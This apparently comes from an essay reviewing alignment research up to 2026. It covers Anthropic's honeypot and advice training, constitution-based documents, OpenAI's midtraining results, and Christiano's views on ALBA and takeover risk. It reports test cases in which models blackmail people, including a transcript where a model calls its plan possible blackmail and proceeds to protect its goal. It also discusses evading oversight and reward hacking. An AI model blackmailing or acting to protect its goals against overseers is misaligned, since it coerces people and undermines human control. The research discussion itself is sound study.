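The advice data in the last row is quite different from the test. A *user* faces the dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by getting around oversight, and the model only gives advice, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Yet this data worked as well as 28 times as much honeypot data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit. Training on honeypots had improved the test score without a matching improvement on that audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on honeypots, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from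 its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

The team also tried choosing the training transcripts with the preference model, Anthropic's reward model for ordinary chat training. This worked even worse than choosing transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The team believes the preference model was poorly calibrated about good behaviour in these settings. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, may likewise choose badly when it starts to use tools if its model of Hugh was trained only on chats.

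The way the advice was written is more encouraging for amplification. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted it, then reviewed each conversation using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the reply to fit. Without the rewrite, misbehaviour was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. With more time and a text to consult, the model produced better judgments than it did at first, and training passed much of the improvement on to a model that answers without those aids. This is close to one round of amplification and distillation, applied to judgment instead of skill. But people wrote the constitution, and one round provides little evidence about errors that build up over many rounds.

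Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on discussions of the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, all written to read like ordinary pretraining text. In one experiment with a large, carefully made set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of these documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

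OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much weaker effects from a related method. (Midtraining comes between pretraining and the later training on tasks.) Documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, it made little difference whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned AI. OpenAI calls these early negative results. They may differ from Anthropic's because the two companies used different documents, models and tests, or because Anthropic's later training was designed to reinforce good behaviour, which reasoning training generally isn't. Nobody has separated these explanations.

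By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic than the May results might suggest. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had already noticed a similar problem. Their models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can evidently learn to describe a character without fully adopting it.

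*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence to the contrary. AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, public benchmarks could already measure all ten failures, whereas ALBA needs good behaviour in situations for which nobody has a benchmark.

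Christiano claimed that a crude understanding of people rules out obvious harm, but it only lets a model predict that people would object. In one of the blackmail transcripts, the model observes that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and carries on because it has a goal to protect. Its training hadn't made the predicted objection enough to stop it. Kutasov and colleagues also say that they wouldn't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack its rewards in environments that encourage it. The better alignment training they describe would therefore have to compete with outcome training that may teach the opposite.

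### Christiano's own view in 2026

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano looks back on "Prosaic AI alignment", a post from later in 2016 with his best guess about what transformative AI would look like, but he never mentions ALBA or act-based agents. In the 2016 post, he called it plausible that a large neural network could reproduce fast human thinking, that simple additions such as memory and attention could turn it into a human-level architecture, and that some form of reinforcement learning could train it. He thinks this describes 2026 well. The wording is cautious, and the passage he quotes doesn't mention pretraining on text, but it fits 2026 much better than his earlier remark that human-level deep learning was "highly improbable". He also wrote the post before the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, existed.

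He is mostly proud of the post but thinks it focused too much on inventing new methods. He now believes he underrated scientific understanding in 2016 and that it should make up the large majority of alignment work.

He also writes that modern AI systems "are not aligned with human intent". But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he is very worried about future ones. The two writers may disagree partly because they apply different standards, and Hubinger was writing about earlier models.

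Christiano puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20 to 30 percent. By "break down" he means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. He counts training on documents about intended behaviour among the existing methods. He worries that very capable models may learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the details. A commenter saw very little reason to expect repeated adjustments to training environments to work for superintelligent systems. Christiano replied that he probably gave such changes a higher chance of helping.

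The Alignment Research Center is instead working on a way to explain automatically, from a network's internal mechanisms, why the network behaves as it does in training, and then to use the explanation to predict its behaviour in situations that developers can't test. Developers could then penalise a model during training for what it is predicted to do in those situations. Christiano contrasts this with training on familiar cases and adjusting the process until the model also behaves well elsewhere. This requires more than informed oversight did, because an explanation must also cover actions the agent hasn't taken. Christiano gives the plan about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.
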